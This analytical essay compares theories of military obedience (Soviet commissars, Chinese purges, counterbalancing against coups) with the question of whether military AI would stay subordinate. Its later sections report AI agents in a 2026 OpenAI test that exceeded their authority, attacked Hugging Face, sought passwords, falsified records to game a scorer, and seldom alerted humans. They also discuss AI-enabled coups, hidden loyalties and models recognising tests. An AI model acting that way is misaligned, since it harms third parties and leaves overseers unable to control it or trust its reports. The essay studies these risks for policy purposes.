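The zampolit was probably not very independent. The CIA's analysts found that he and the commander needed each other. The commander needed a good political assessment to get promoted, the zampolit was his subordinate, and both men's careers depended on how well the unit performed. This limited conflict between them, but it also gave the zampolit a reason to hide the unit's problems. The KGB's men did not depend on the unit's performance in this way, which may be one reason the party kept them there.

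The leaders can't have learned much about officers' beliefs from their party membership. Over 90 per cent of the armed forces belonged to the party or its youth league, and the CIA's analysts thought that political lessons bored the average soldier. But the party could threaten officers with expulsion, because an officer who lost his party card had little hope of promotion.

### Conflict, shared interests or participation?

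Western scholars agreed on most of this machinery but disagreed about why the army obeyed.

Roman Kolkowicz, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, thought the Soviet party and army were in permanent conflict. In Petersen's summary, he contrasted officers' taste for elitism, autonomy, nationalism and heroism with the party's demand for equality, subordination, internationalism and anonymity. The army obeyed because the party watched it, bought it off and frightened it. In *The Soviet Army and the Communist Party* (1966), Kolkowicz expected the balance of power to shift towards the officers, because complex weapons were turning them from expendable commanders into technicians the country couldn't do without.

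William Odom, an American army officer and scholar, argued in the 1970s that no such line divided the two sides. Soviet officers were party men who had made their careers in the party's system and shared its main aims. When quarrels occurred, they were between factions that each included soldiers and civilians.

Timothy Colton, another political scientist, thought the army obeyed because it benefited from obeying. Officers advised and bargained with the party, which gave them much of what they wanted. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Colton writes that officers intervene "when their perceived interests are being denied or threatened by civilian policy".

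Later work moved away from Kolkowicz. Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, concludes that subjective control describes the Soviet army of the early 1920s well, but that the relationship came to look more like objective control as officers absorbed the regime's values. Huntington had not expected this under a party that supervised its officers so closely.

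Taylor offers an alternative to all three readings, giving most weight to *organisational culture*, the beliefs officers share about what an army is for. He argues that Russian and Soviet officers came to believe that they should not decide who rules. He also distinguishes intervention from *military arbitration*, which occurs when rival leaders both claim lawful power and the army has to decide whose orders to follow. Unlike Finer, he studies cases where soldiers did not intervene as carefully as he studies coups.

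Marshal Zhukov's fall seems at first to support Kolkowicz. Zhukov was the most famous Soviet general of the Second World War and became defence minister in 1955. He wanted to get rid of what Connolly calls "meddling zampolits", and they disappeared from the companies that year. In June 1957 he helped Khrushchev defeat his rivals in the party's ruling Presidium by having military aircraft fly Central Committee members to Moscow to overrule it. That October, while Zhukov was abroad, Khrushchev had him dismissed, and the party accused him of weakening its control over the army.

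The quarrel was about political control, as Kolkowicz would expect, but the army did not take Zhukov's side. Other marshals, including Ivan Konev, denounced him, which fits Odom's claim that such disputes divided soldiers as well as civilians. Colton could add that the army lost very little, since another career soldier, Marshal Malinovsky, replaced him. On Taylor's account, officers did not consider resisting because it was not their place.

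This case doesn't show which explanation is right, because fear, ambition, satisfaction and principle would each have kept the army quiet. A marshal who spoke up for Zhukov would have risked his career, and Konev had long been Zhukov's rival.

August 1991 is a better test, because by then the army had strong grievances. Mikhail Gorbachev had cut its budget and pulled it out of Eastern Europe, and he was about to sign a treaty that would have loosened the Soviet Union. According to Petersen's notes, Colton had predicted that such changes would make the army act to protect itself. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, did join the plot against Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow.

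Most officers did not follow Yazov, though, and the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup. Colton's theory therefore explains the minister better than the officer corps.

The theories of Kolkowicz and Odom do worse. If, as Kolkowicz argued, only party control held back an army with its own ambitions, the army should have become more assertive as that control weakened. If, as Odom argued, officers and party shared the same interests, officers should have defended the party, but they let Boris Yeltsin ban it in Russia within three months of the coup. Odom could fairly reply that by 1991 many party leaders no longer defended it either.

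The coup also exposed a weakness in the system of watchers. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the chairman of the KGB, was one of the coup's main organisers. The special departments could warn him about disloyal officers, but nobody inside the system was well placed to warn Gorbachev about Kryuchkov.

Taylor's idea of arbitration fits the three days well. A committee of ministers and the elected president of Russia were both giving orders, and officers who thought that choosing rulers was not their job had reason not to take sides. But Singh's account also fits, because officers who were only waiting to see who would win would have held back too.

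The events of the following autumn support Taylor's argument more clearly. The army's grievances were worse, party control had gone and the central government was falling apart, yet no unit tried to stop the dissolution of the Soviet Union in December. Some officers must have doubted that others would join them, but such doubts rarely prevent every attempt. Junior officers in many poorer countries have attempted coups with much less reason.

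### The Party commands the gun

In China the Communist Party still controls the army through political officers. Mao Zedong said in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and that the gun must never command the Party. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party, and it fought for more than twenty years before the People's Republic was founded.

China also kept the joint command that the Soviet Union gave up in 1942. A commander and a political commissar of equal standing lead each unit from the regiment upwards, and a party committee takes the major decisions. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army went without him, and he was imprisoned. Because no Chinese general commands alone, others could still pass on the party's orders after he refused.

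The Central Military Commission is at the top of China's military. It is a party body with a state counterpart that has almost the same members. Xi Jinping chairs both, and the commission had seven members in 2022, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). By 2026, five of the six generals who had sat on it with him were gone.

- The party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, in June 2024.
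- In October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman, and Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work.
- In January 2026 it placed Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, under investigation.

The national legislature took Zhang and Liu off the state commission in August, and on 29 October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed their expulsion from the party. It confirmed 33 expulsions that day, and Khaama Press' *China's Record Party Purge* reports that 16 of those expelled were generals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, counted more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026.

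The only general left on the commission is Zhang Shengmin, who led the purge. He was a commissar for decades before becoming the army's chief discipline inspector, and he has little command experience, according to Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026), a Vietnamese account of New York Times reporting. In October he also joined the Politburo, which Wright's *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (2026) calls China's most powerful political body.

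Nobody outside the leadership knows the reason for the purge. The official charge is breaches of discipline and law, and the army's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of damaging Xi's authority. Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026) quotes Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst, who thinks Xi is removing officers he considers disloyal together with their subordinates. It also quotes Victor Shih, a political scientist, who points to opportunities for bribery in military procurement. Both may be right, since generals who sell promotions build networks of officers who owe them favours.

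Xi's control looks very firm by Desch's test of who gets their way. He removed the country's most senior officer, a veteran of the 1979 war with Vietnam and an old associate, and no unit resisted, though in many countries such a removal could easily have provoked a coup.

The purge makes the system of political officers look weaker. If the charges are true, commissars at every level either missed the misconduct or took part in it. Miao Hua, whose department supervised them, was purged in 2025. Zhong Shaojun, Xi's military aide, was supposed to be, in Shih's words, Xi's eyes and ears, but he lost his post in the national legislature in August 2026. CSIS found that Xi himself had promoted many of the purged generals. A ruler who has to remove the people he chose to watch the army probably can't tell which officers are loyal.

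Both judgements can be true, because a party may be strong enough to dismiss anyone and still know very little about the people it keeps. Stalin's party was in the same position during his purge. According to Petersen's notes, Colton held that control of the Red Army had passed from the commissars to the secret police by the mid-1930s. Zhang Shengmin's rise from commissar to inspector suggests that a similar shift is happening in China.

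### Why rival forces stop coups

Few governments have a party with millions of members to watch their soldiers. Many instead use *counterbalancing*, which means keeping separate armed forces, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia, so that no single force can seize power unopposed.

Rival forces may make a coup harder to coordinate, since they have their own commanders and communications and plotters have to win over more people. They may also give some soldiers a reason to fight back. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, tested both explanations with data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving soldiers a reason to resist.

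Singh's game shows why. An officer who disliked a coup scored 1 for joining a successful one and 2 for helping to defeat it, so he joined only if *p*, the chance that others would join, was above two-thirds. Now suppose he commands a presidential guard that the plotters would disband, so joining a successful coup is worth only 0.5 to him. He joins only if 0.5*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above four-fifths. Other officers who expect him to hold out longer become less willing to join.

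A presidential guard protects the ruler from a coup only if it prefers him to the plotters. In July 2023 General Tchiani, who commanded the presidential guard, took power in Niger, and a month later the head of the Republican Guard overthrew the president of Gabon. A guard commander can seize the president with his own troops, so he doesn't need to win over the whole army at first.

Taylor cites Edward Luttwak's finding that, up to the late 1970s, no paramilitary force had defended its government once a coup was under way. This is hard to reconcile with De Bruin's result. Luttwak may have defined paramilitary forces or defence narrowly, and De Bruin had several more decades of evidence. Her systematic comparison deserves more weight, but Luttwak's finding is a reason not to assume that a guard will fight just because it exists.

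### More attempts, fewer successes and more civil wars

Rival forces create risks even when they work. The regular army sees money, weapons and status going to a competitor, which is one of the strongest grievances that Finer described. According to Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches, an early paper of hers found that counterbalancing often provokes the coups it is meant to prevent, but makes them less likely to succeed. Her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) also concludes that the regular army's resentment can provoke new attempts. She warns too that a coup may escalate into civil war, because soldiers with a reason to resist it also have a reason to keep fighting.

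The following invented figures show how these effects combine.

| | One army | Army and rival force |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a coup attempt in a year | 4% | 6% |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of a successful coup in a year | 2% | 1.8% |
| Chance of a failed attempt in a year | 2% | 4.2% |
| Chance of civil war, if one failed attempt in ten leads to it | 0.2% | 0.42% |

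With these figures, the ruler is slightly safer, but the country is about twice as likely to have a civil war. The ruler gains as long as the number of attempts grows by less than two-thirds (50 divided by 30 is about 1.67), though a much smaller increase may leave the public worse off.

Sudan shows that a rival force can fail to protect the ruler who created it, and that its rivalry with the army can outlast him. President Omar al-Bashir turned militias that had fought for him in Darfur into the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to his army. In April 2019 they joined the army in removing him. The two forces seized power together in October 2021, then went to war with each other in April 2023 after a dispute over merging the Rapid Support Forces into the army.

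The risk is probably greatest while a ruler is setting up a new force, because the army can already see the threat and the new force can't yet fight. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from research showing that the timing of such measures is essential to their success, and examines how a failed coup affects counterbalancing by dictators. A failed coup gives a ruler a chance to do this, since the plotters have revealed themselves and the rest of the army is eager to look loyal. Within days of the July 2016 coup attempt, for instance, the Turkish government moved the gendarmerie from the armed forces' chain of command to the interior ministry's.

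### The cost in war, and when rulers pay it

Political supervision and counterbalancing both weaken an army. Supervision takes up training time and makes officers cautious. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966) reports that the party kept officers unsure of their standing, and that party leaders knew this harmed morale and efficiency but accepted the harm to keep control. Counterbalancing divides weapons and good recruits between forces that seldom train together, and the best units often stay near the capital to protect the ruler.

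Accepting these drawbacks can make sense for a ruler who fears his own officers more than a foreign enemy. A dictator may survive a lost war, as Saddam Hussein did in 1991, but a successful coup removes him and often kills him. He will therefore accept considerable military weakness to make a coup slightly less likely, even though his soldiers and his country suffer most from it.

A ruler may loosen control of his army when defeat threatens to bring him down too. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam gave his commanders more freedom and expanded the Republican Guard from a palace guard into a large fighting force. Iraq retook the peninsula in 1988. Stalin also loosened control in 1942, but the return of the commissars in 1941 shows that a foreign threat does not always have this effect. Connolly links their return to the welcome that some Ukrainians gave the invading Germans.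 A ruler who thinks his own people may go over to the enemy will want more supervision, even if it weakens the army.

Because China is not at war, Xi can purge his commanders without immediately facing much of the harm to the army. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the purge strengthens his control but raises doubts about the army's readiness, especially over Taiwan. Xi's stated aim is to have the army ready to invade the island in 2027. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Infobae, expects the upheaval to limit preparations for a major conflict in the short term. Xi's decision to go ahead anyway suggests that he either does not expect to fight soon or would not trust his former generals with a war.

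The Rio Times also reports that one CSIS expert thinks replacing so many officers could eventually produce a more capable army. The Red Army recovered from Stalin's purge, but slowly. Four years after the purge began, the Germans drove it back to the outskirts of Moscow, although the surprise of the attack and Stalin's orders were also to blame.

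## Would an AI system entrusted with force stay subordinate?

A ruler who fears his officers might want to give some of their work to machines, which have no regiment, class or region to favour. The research organisation Forethought considers this dangerous in *AI-Enabled Coups*, because even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers who may refuse to help, and AI systems loyal to one person would remove that dependence. Forethought worries most about armed forces, where autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers who might refuse. It also warns that an AI system could have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect.

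*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and may be cheaper. It also predicts that human oversight will become impractical as operations grow more opaque. Finer, Huntington and Feaver had only people in mind, but we can ask most of their questions about AI systems too.

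### What armed forces delegate now

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, describes a range of automation, from systems that offer options a person can accept or reject to systems that act without anyone approving the action at the time.

Some weapons have long been able to act with little human input. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves onto a target that a pilot has chosen, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Targeting software such as the American military's Maven system searches images and sensor data and suggests targets for people to review. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 required that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment",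 but did not specify a level. Armed forces disclose little about how they use AI in cyber operations.

These systems make narrow decisions, and none decides whether a country goes to war. But a person's formal approval can hide how much the software has decided. An officer who has a minute to review fifty suggested targets can't check them properly. *Beyond Killer Robots* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complexity can make oversight more formal than meaningful. The officer is then like Feaver's minister, who depends on the advice of the people he is supposed to control.

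*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, gives a reason to doubt that armies will be able to delegate much more to AI. AI needs plenty of data and opportunities for training, but war is rare, confused and unpredictable, so AI's success in business may be a poor guide to its performance in combat. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but wars are no easier to learn from. For now, an AI weapon is probably more likely to do harm by mistake than by disobeying.

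### Motives without pay or promotion

An AI system has no salary, family or career, so most of the motives that Finer found in officers don't apply to it. The best evidence on what might replace them comes from a civilian accident in July 2026.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of copies, each with its own task, and intended to keep them offline and apart from one another. OpenAI calls these copies agents, in a different sense from Feaver's, because they work through a task by themselves using computer tools. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to do either.

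METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents did it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI, along with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that many of the agents looked for ways to cheat because their tasks could not be done in the intended way. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems would show how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

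| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully, and a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what caused its behaviour. But Hugging Face's staff came to a similar view. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

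The agents were shirking in Feaver's sense and had little in common with Nasser's Free Officers. They were trying to pass a test and went far beyond their authority to do it. This is only partly reassuring, because two-thirds of the agents in the sample also sought infrastructure or passwords, which are useful for almost any purpose. Finer's military syndicalists likewise began with the needs of war and ended up claiming a say in the economy and foreign policy.

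Something like a corporate spirit also appeared within days. Agents wrote about helping their "peers" and the "collective", and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents thus quickly acquired some of the advantages that Finer credited to armies: a signals network, a rough hierarchy and fellow feeling. But they had little discipline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents ignored one another's requests and interfered with one another's work.

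The attack also spread somewhat like a coup in Singh's account. Once one agent had shown that a way in existed, participation among agents on the message board rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The message board served the same purpose as the radio station in a coup, since it let every agent see what the others were doing. But the agents had no reason to fear being on the losing side of a battle, so imitation may explain their behaviour better than calculation.

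METR does not report any model claiming anything like knowledge of the national interest. That is weak evidence about military systems, because a software test gives a model little reason to think about the nation. An AI system that advises on strategy would have to reason about what the country needs, and Finer thought officers began to go wrong when they did the same.

### How training shapes disposition

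OpenAI traces some of the agents' behaviour to their training. Developers train such models partly by rewarding successful results, and OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes cases where a model earned a reward by exploiting its surroundings in unintended ways. This behaviour became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident. Similarly, an army that promoted officers for winning by forbidden means could expect more of them to use such means.

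The tasks made this worse, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Donnithorne warned civilians not to mistake failure to carry out an impossible order for shirking. The agents show that a persistent subordinate given an impossible order may also exceed his authority to try to achieve the result. A targeting system told to find enemy positions where there are none could cause a much worse accident. Such a system needs to be able to report that it can't do the task, and its training must not teach it that this counts as failure.

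### Would a state come to depend on them?

States could come to depend on military AI much as governments in Finer's latent crises depended on soldiers, but they would also depend on the companies that supply it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that a state remains legally responsible for its military action but increasingly relies on companies for models, computing power, data systems and interfaces. Keeping a person in charge of each decision is not enough, because the supplier may in effect limit what the military can do. The paper proposes designing military systems so the state can replace one model with another.

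*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that military use of civilian AI puts its suppliers at risk. Under the Geneva Conventions' Protocol I, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, but it is unclear how this applies to a model or data centre that both civilians and soldiers use. A supplier's interests in a war may therefore differ from the government's.

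Dependence on software would also weaken some of the defences that have stopped coups. Kapp failed partly because officials would not work for him, and in Algiers the rebel generals lost the support of their own conscripts. If software did the work of those officials and conscripts and obeyed whoever controlled it, a usurper would need far fewer people to cooperate. Finer's argument that ruling by force takes too much effort would be weaker too, because a regime with enough machines could sustain that effort.

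An AI system that openly claimed to rule would probably have less public support than a junta, which can at least appeal to the army's standing as a national symbol. *Beyond Killer Robots* expects the public to support military AI least when it uses lethal force autonomously. But Finer found that armies in developed countries were more successful when they worked behind lawful ministers, and an AI system would not need public acceptance to have that kind of influence, because people seldom ask which software drafted an order that a minister has signed.

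### Catching and punishing software

Feaver's theory requires civilians to notice shirking before they can punish it, and the July incident shows how many steps noticing can involve.

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it.
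- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared server. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
- Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as missing signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know that the message board existed or how significant it was. Someone has to see the misconduct, understand it and tell a person who can stop it. If each step independently works 70 per cent of the time, all three work only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). Buying better sensors would help a defence ministry with only the first step.

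Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw very little reasoning about deceiving people. They did it because they expected someone to check their work, and like the workers in Cowen and Glazer's model, they fitted their cheating to what they thought the monitoring measured. OpenAI's scorer never made the check they expected, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

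Punishment is even harder to apply to software. An officer fears dismissal because he could lose his career, pension and reputation. A software agent stops running anyway when its task or budget ends. Agents were most often persuaded to take fatal risks when they had little budget left or thought they had already failed. Agents in that position had even less to lose than General MacArthur did near the end of his career.

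Developers can switch a model off and retrain it. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family behind the incident and locked away its files. On 29 July they found and shut down another version. Even the company that built the model took nearly a week to find a version it had missed, and it would have had much less chance of recalling a stolen copy. Retraining changes what the system tends to do instead of frightening it into behaving differently, and no government can reliably change its officers' inclinations in this way. But the developer must know which behaviour it is rewarding, and OpenAI's training had strengthened the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing in time.

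OpenAI could also stop more easily because the main model was a research prototype that it never meant to release. A country at war could not easily switch off the system that runs its air defences. The more a state depends on an AI system, the less believable its threat to shut it down becomes. Feaver's theory has the same problem in countries where soldiers do not accept punishment.

### Can training instil civil supremacy?

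By Finer's standard, an AI system would have to accept civil supremacy as well as be skilled. Many of the agents in July recognised the limits of their authority. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Most of the agents that recognised such limits went ahead anyway.

A few agents held back. One refused to take part. Another considered using access it had gained improperly to email a real researcher, asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as manipulation of a person. The agents followed a rule in this case, but they sought permission from one another. METR found no agent that alerted a human, and its search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Civil supremacy requires a subordinate to take his doubts to the legitimate superior, and the agents almost entirely failed to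 do this.

The setting may exaggerate the problem, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. But a military might also have reason to remove safeguards, since a cyber weapon that refuses to attack is useless.

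OpenAI has since reported better behaviour from a newer model, released in September 2026. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test based on the incident, which checks whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task will exceed its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. In a separate simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

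These results suggest that training can teach a model to respect limits, at least in situations similar to the one that went wrong. They are weaker evidence of how often it will do so. If a model breaks its limits in one of every 100 cases on average, a test with 300 independent cases will still find no breach about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An army that used that model 5,000 times a day would have about 50 breaches a day.

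A more serious problem is that the model may recognise the test. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra frequently considers whether its surroundings are simulated. This makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. It might also make some bad behaviour in tests less alarming, but the institute noted that other companies' models had mistaken real systems for simulations and then exceeded their authority. A targeting system that mistook a real strike for an exercise would be dangerous even if it were perfectly loyal.

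Officers, too, behave better when they know that someone is assessing them. But a developer can put software through the same staged crisis thousands of times, which no minister can do with a general. The developer can also read the model's written reasoning, though eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra became harder to monitor in this way even as it did better in tests. OpenAI has built a system to watch that reasoning for signs of misconduct, but warns that it may miss some or act too late.

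### Where the comparison breaks down

An army is made up of different people, and disagreements among them have often protected governments. In Algiers, the air force would not carry rebel troops to France. Copies of one AI model lack these differences. If ten officers each had a 10 per cent chance of following an unlawful order and decided independently, the chance that all ten would follow it is one in ten billion. For ten copies of a model that has the same 10 per cent chance but always makes the same choice in every copy, it is 10 per cent.

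| | Ten officers who decide independently | Ten copies that always decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one follows the order | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten follow it | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

If the units are copies of one system, a single rogue unit is less likely, but the failure of the whole force is much more likely. The July agents were somewhere between identical copies and independent individuals, because they received different tasks and a few declined to join. Human officers are not fully independent either, since they watch one another, as Singh showed.

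The same problem affects the watchers. Using several watchers helps only if they work independently, and three copies of the same model may all miss the same plot. METR had so much material to analyse that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledged that it would have struggled to tell if the model's analysis was deceptive. Governments could have models from different developers watch one another, much as some rulers use rival forces, but models trained on similar data and in similar ways may still share faults.

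The theories also treat disobedience mainly as a danger, but human disobedience has sometimes prevented disaster. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether military AI can leave room for such disobedience. It suggests that each country may be safer if its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, even humans that country does not trust.

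Rosa Brooks, an American law professor (not Risa Brooks, who wrote about Huntington's paradoxes), goes further in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025). She argues that a narrow focus on civil-military relations hides risks to democracy that come from new means of coercion rather than from the military. Her criticism applies to Desch's test of who gets their way. A president whose drones always did what he wanted would pass that test even if he were using them to stay in office after losing an election.

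## Whom should an AI system entrusted with force obey?

A usurper needs help from many people, and any of them may refuse, as Kapp and the generals in Algiers found. A government that gives soldiers' and officials' work to software has to decide beforehand whose orders the software will follow and whether it may refuse any of them.

### How a few people could take power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. In the simplest case, a head of state has military AI systems built to obey the chain of command without question. Because he is at the top of that chain, they will also obey his order to close parliament.

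Someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to him. Because AI systems increasingly help to build later ones, that loyalty could spread into systems that a defence ministry buys years afterwards. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than their opponents can respond.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that plotters would not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest stood aside. This fits Singh's account. Machines with a shared loyalty would not need to predict one another's choices, so the plotters would only have to worry about what the human units would do.

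They want developers to write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions, and governments to require that official AI systems obey the law and favour no individual. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and strict security would stop anyone from tampering with a model. Several independent bodies would have access to the strongest systems, so that no group could get far ahead of the others.

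A president who wants loyal machines may also be in charge of buying them, so the safeguards have to come from people he doesn't appoint and be in place before he wants to break them. Wider access has its own risk, because a system that helps a legislature check the army can also help a criminal who steals it. The whole argument is a forecast, since today's armed forces still depend on people for almost everything.

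A reader who commented on the report argued that someone who uses AI for a coup can't easily use people to keep the AI under control, so he has to trust it. This would make it much easier for a system with aims of its own to take power instead of him. That risk should make a sensible usurper hesitate, but it also means that such a coup could end worse than an ordinary one.

### What a soldier must refuse

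Armies already have a rule that soldiers must not obey manifestly unlawful orders. In October 1956 the Israeli border police brought forward a curfew on Arab villages while many villagers were still out at work, and had orders to shoot anyone found outside. At Kafr Qasim they killed nearly fifty people who were coming home. In several neighbouring villages, officers with the same orders let people through. An Israeli military court convicted several of the men, and one of its judges wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has something like a black flag flying over it.

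The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, is based on the same idea. A soldier on trial can plead superior orders only if he had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. American courts-martial ask whether a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was illegal. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in 1968, but a court-martial convicted him of murder in 1971.

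The rule favours obedience. A soldier who refuses a lawful order commits an offence, but one who obeys an unlawful order is usually not punished if a sensible person would not have recognised that it was unlawful. This suits people who have seconds to decide and know little about the wider operation.

The duty to refuse obviously criminal orders protects civilians from massacre much better than it protects a government from a coup. An order to guard a radio station or cut a telephone line doesn't look like a crime, and each soldier sees only his own part. The Iraqi coup of 1958 began with a lawful order to march through Baghdad. Software could make this worse, because a plotter could split a takeover into thousands of small tasks for copies of the same model, none of which would look suspicious.

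### Building the duty into software

In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter rule for AI agents, meaning systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. They want developers to design these agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, whoever gives the order. They warn that agents without this constraint would be "AI henchmen". The threat of prison cannot deter software, so its obedience to the law has to come from its design. They would also give agents legal duties without the rights of a legal person.

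O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) apply this to the state in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. They argue that a government should verify that an agent will obey the law, even when officials tell it not to, before giving it any government power.

They mean only some laws. In the discussion of an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe explained that he meant a defined set of rules made by humans. One reader thought the idea would then add little, because an AI that follows people's preferences would already obey any obviously good law. That may be true of an AI that serves everybody's preferences, but an AI that serves a president's preferences would most need a duty to obey the law when he wanted to break it.

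Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal half of the proposal workable, noting that Spanish law already gives duties to some bodies that are not legal persons. She is less sure of the technical half, because a model might comply during evaluation and break the law once oversight weakens. Tests show that this is hard to rule out for GPT-6 Astra, which often considers whether its surroundings are simulated.

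Even an AI system that always followed the law could be misused, because a ruler may be able to change the law. After March 1933, Hitler's government could make laws without the Reichstag. A law-following system would have obeyed that government, unless its rules included some that no government could repeal.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants them to use judgement as well as obey the law. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation as Forethought, that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

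To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. A few prohibitions are absolute, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control, but Askell and colleagues intend these for flagrant cases. Claude may refuse to take part, as a conscientious objector does, but they want it to object openly and not to deceive, sabotage or try to take control from the people in charge of it.

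Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, think this document's constitutional language obscures the fact that a company holds the power. The complaint is fair, because a national constitution gets its authority from the people it governs, whereas Anthropic wrote this one and can rewrite it. Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, regrets that the document does not name human rights explicitly, an omission that could matter most in surveillance and armed conflict.

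*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, reports that the constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the military, which is the most awkward point for a comparison with soldiers. Court records from 2026 show that this version has some of the commercial version's safeguards, but they do not show how far the constitution shaped it.

### The Pentagon's policy

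American policy leaves these decisions to people. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and it still appears to be in effect. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the Pentagon's three categories as current: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and fully autonomous weapons.

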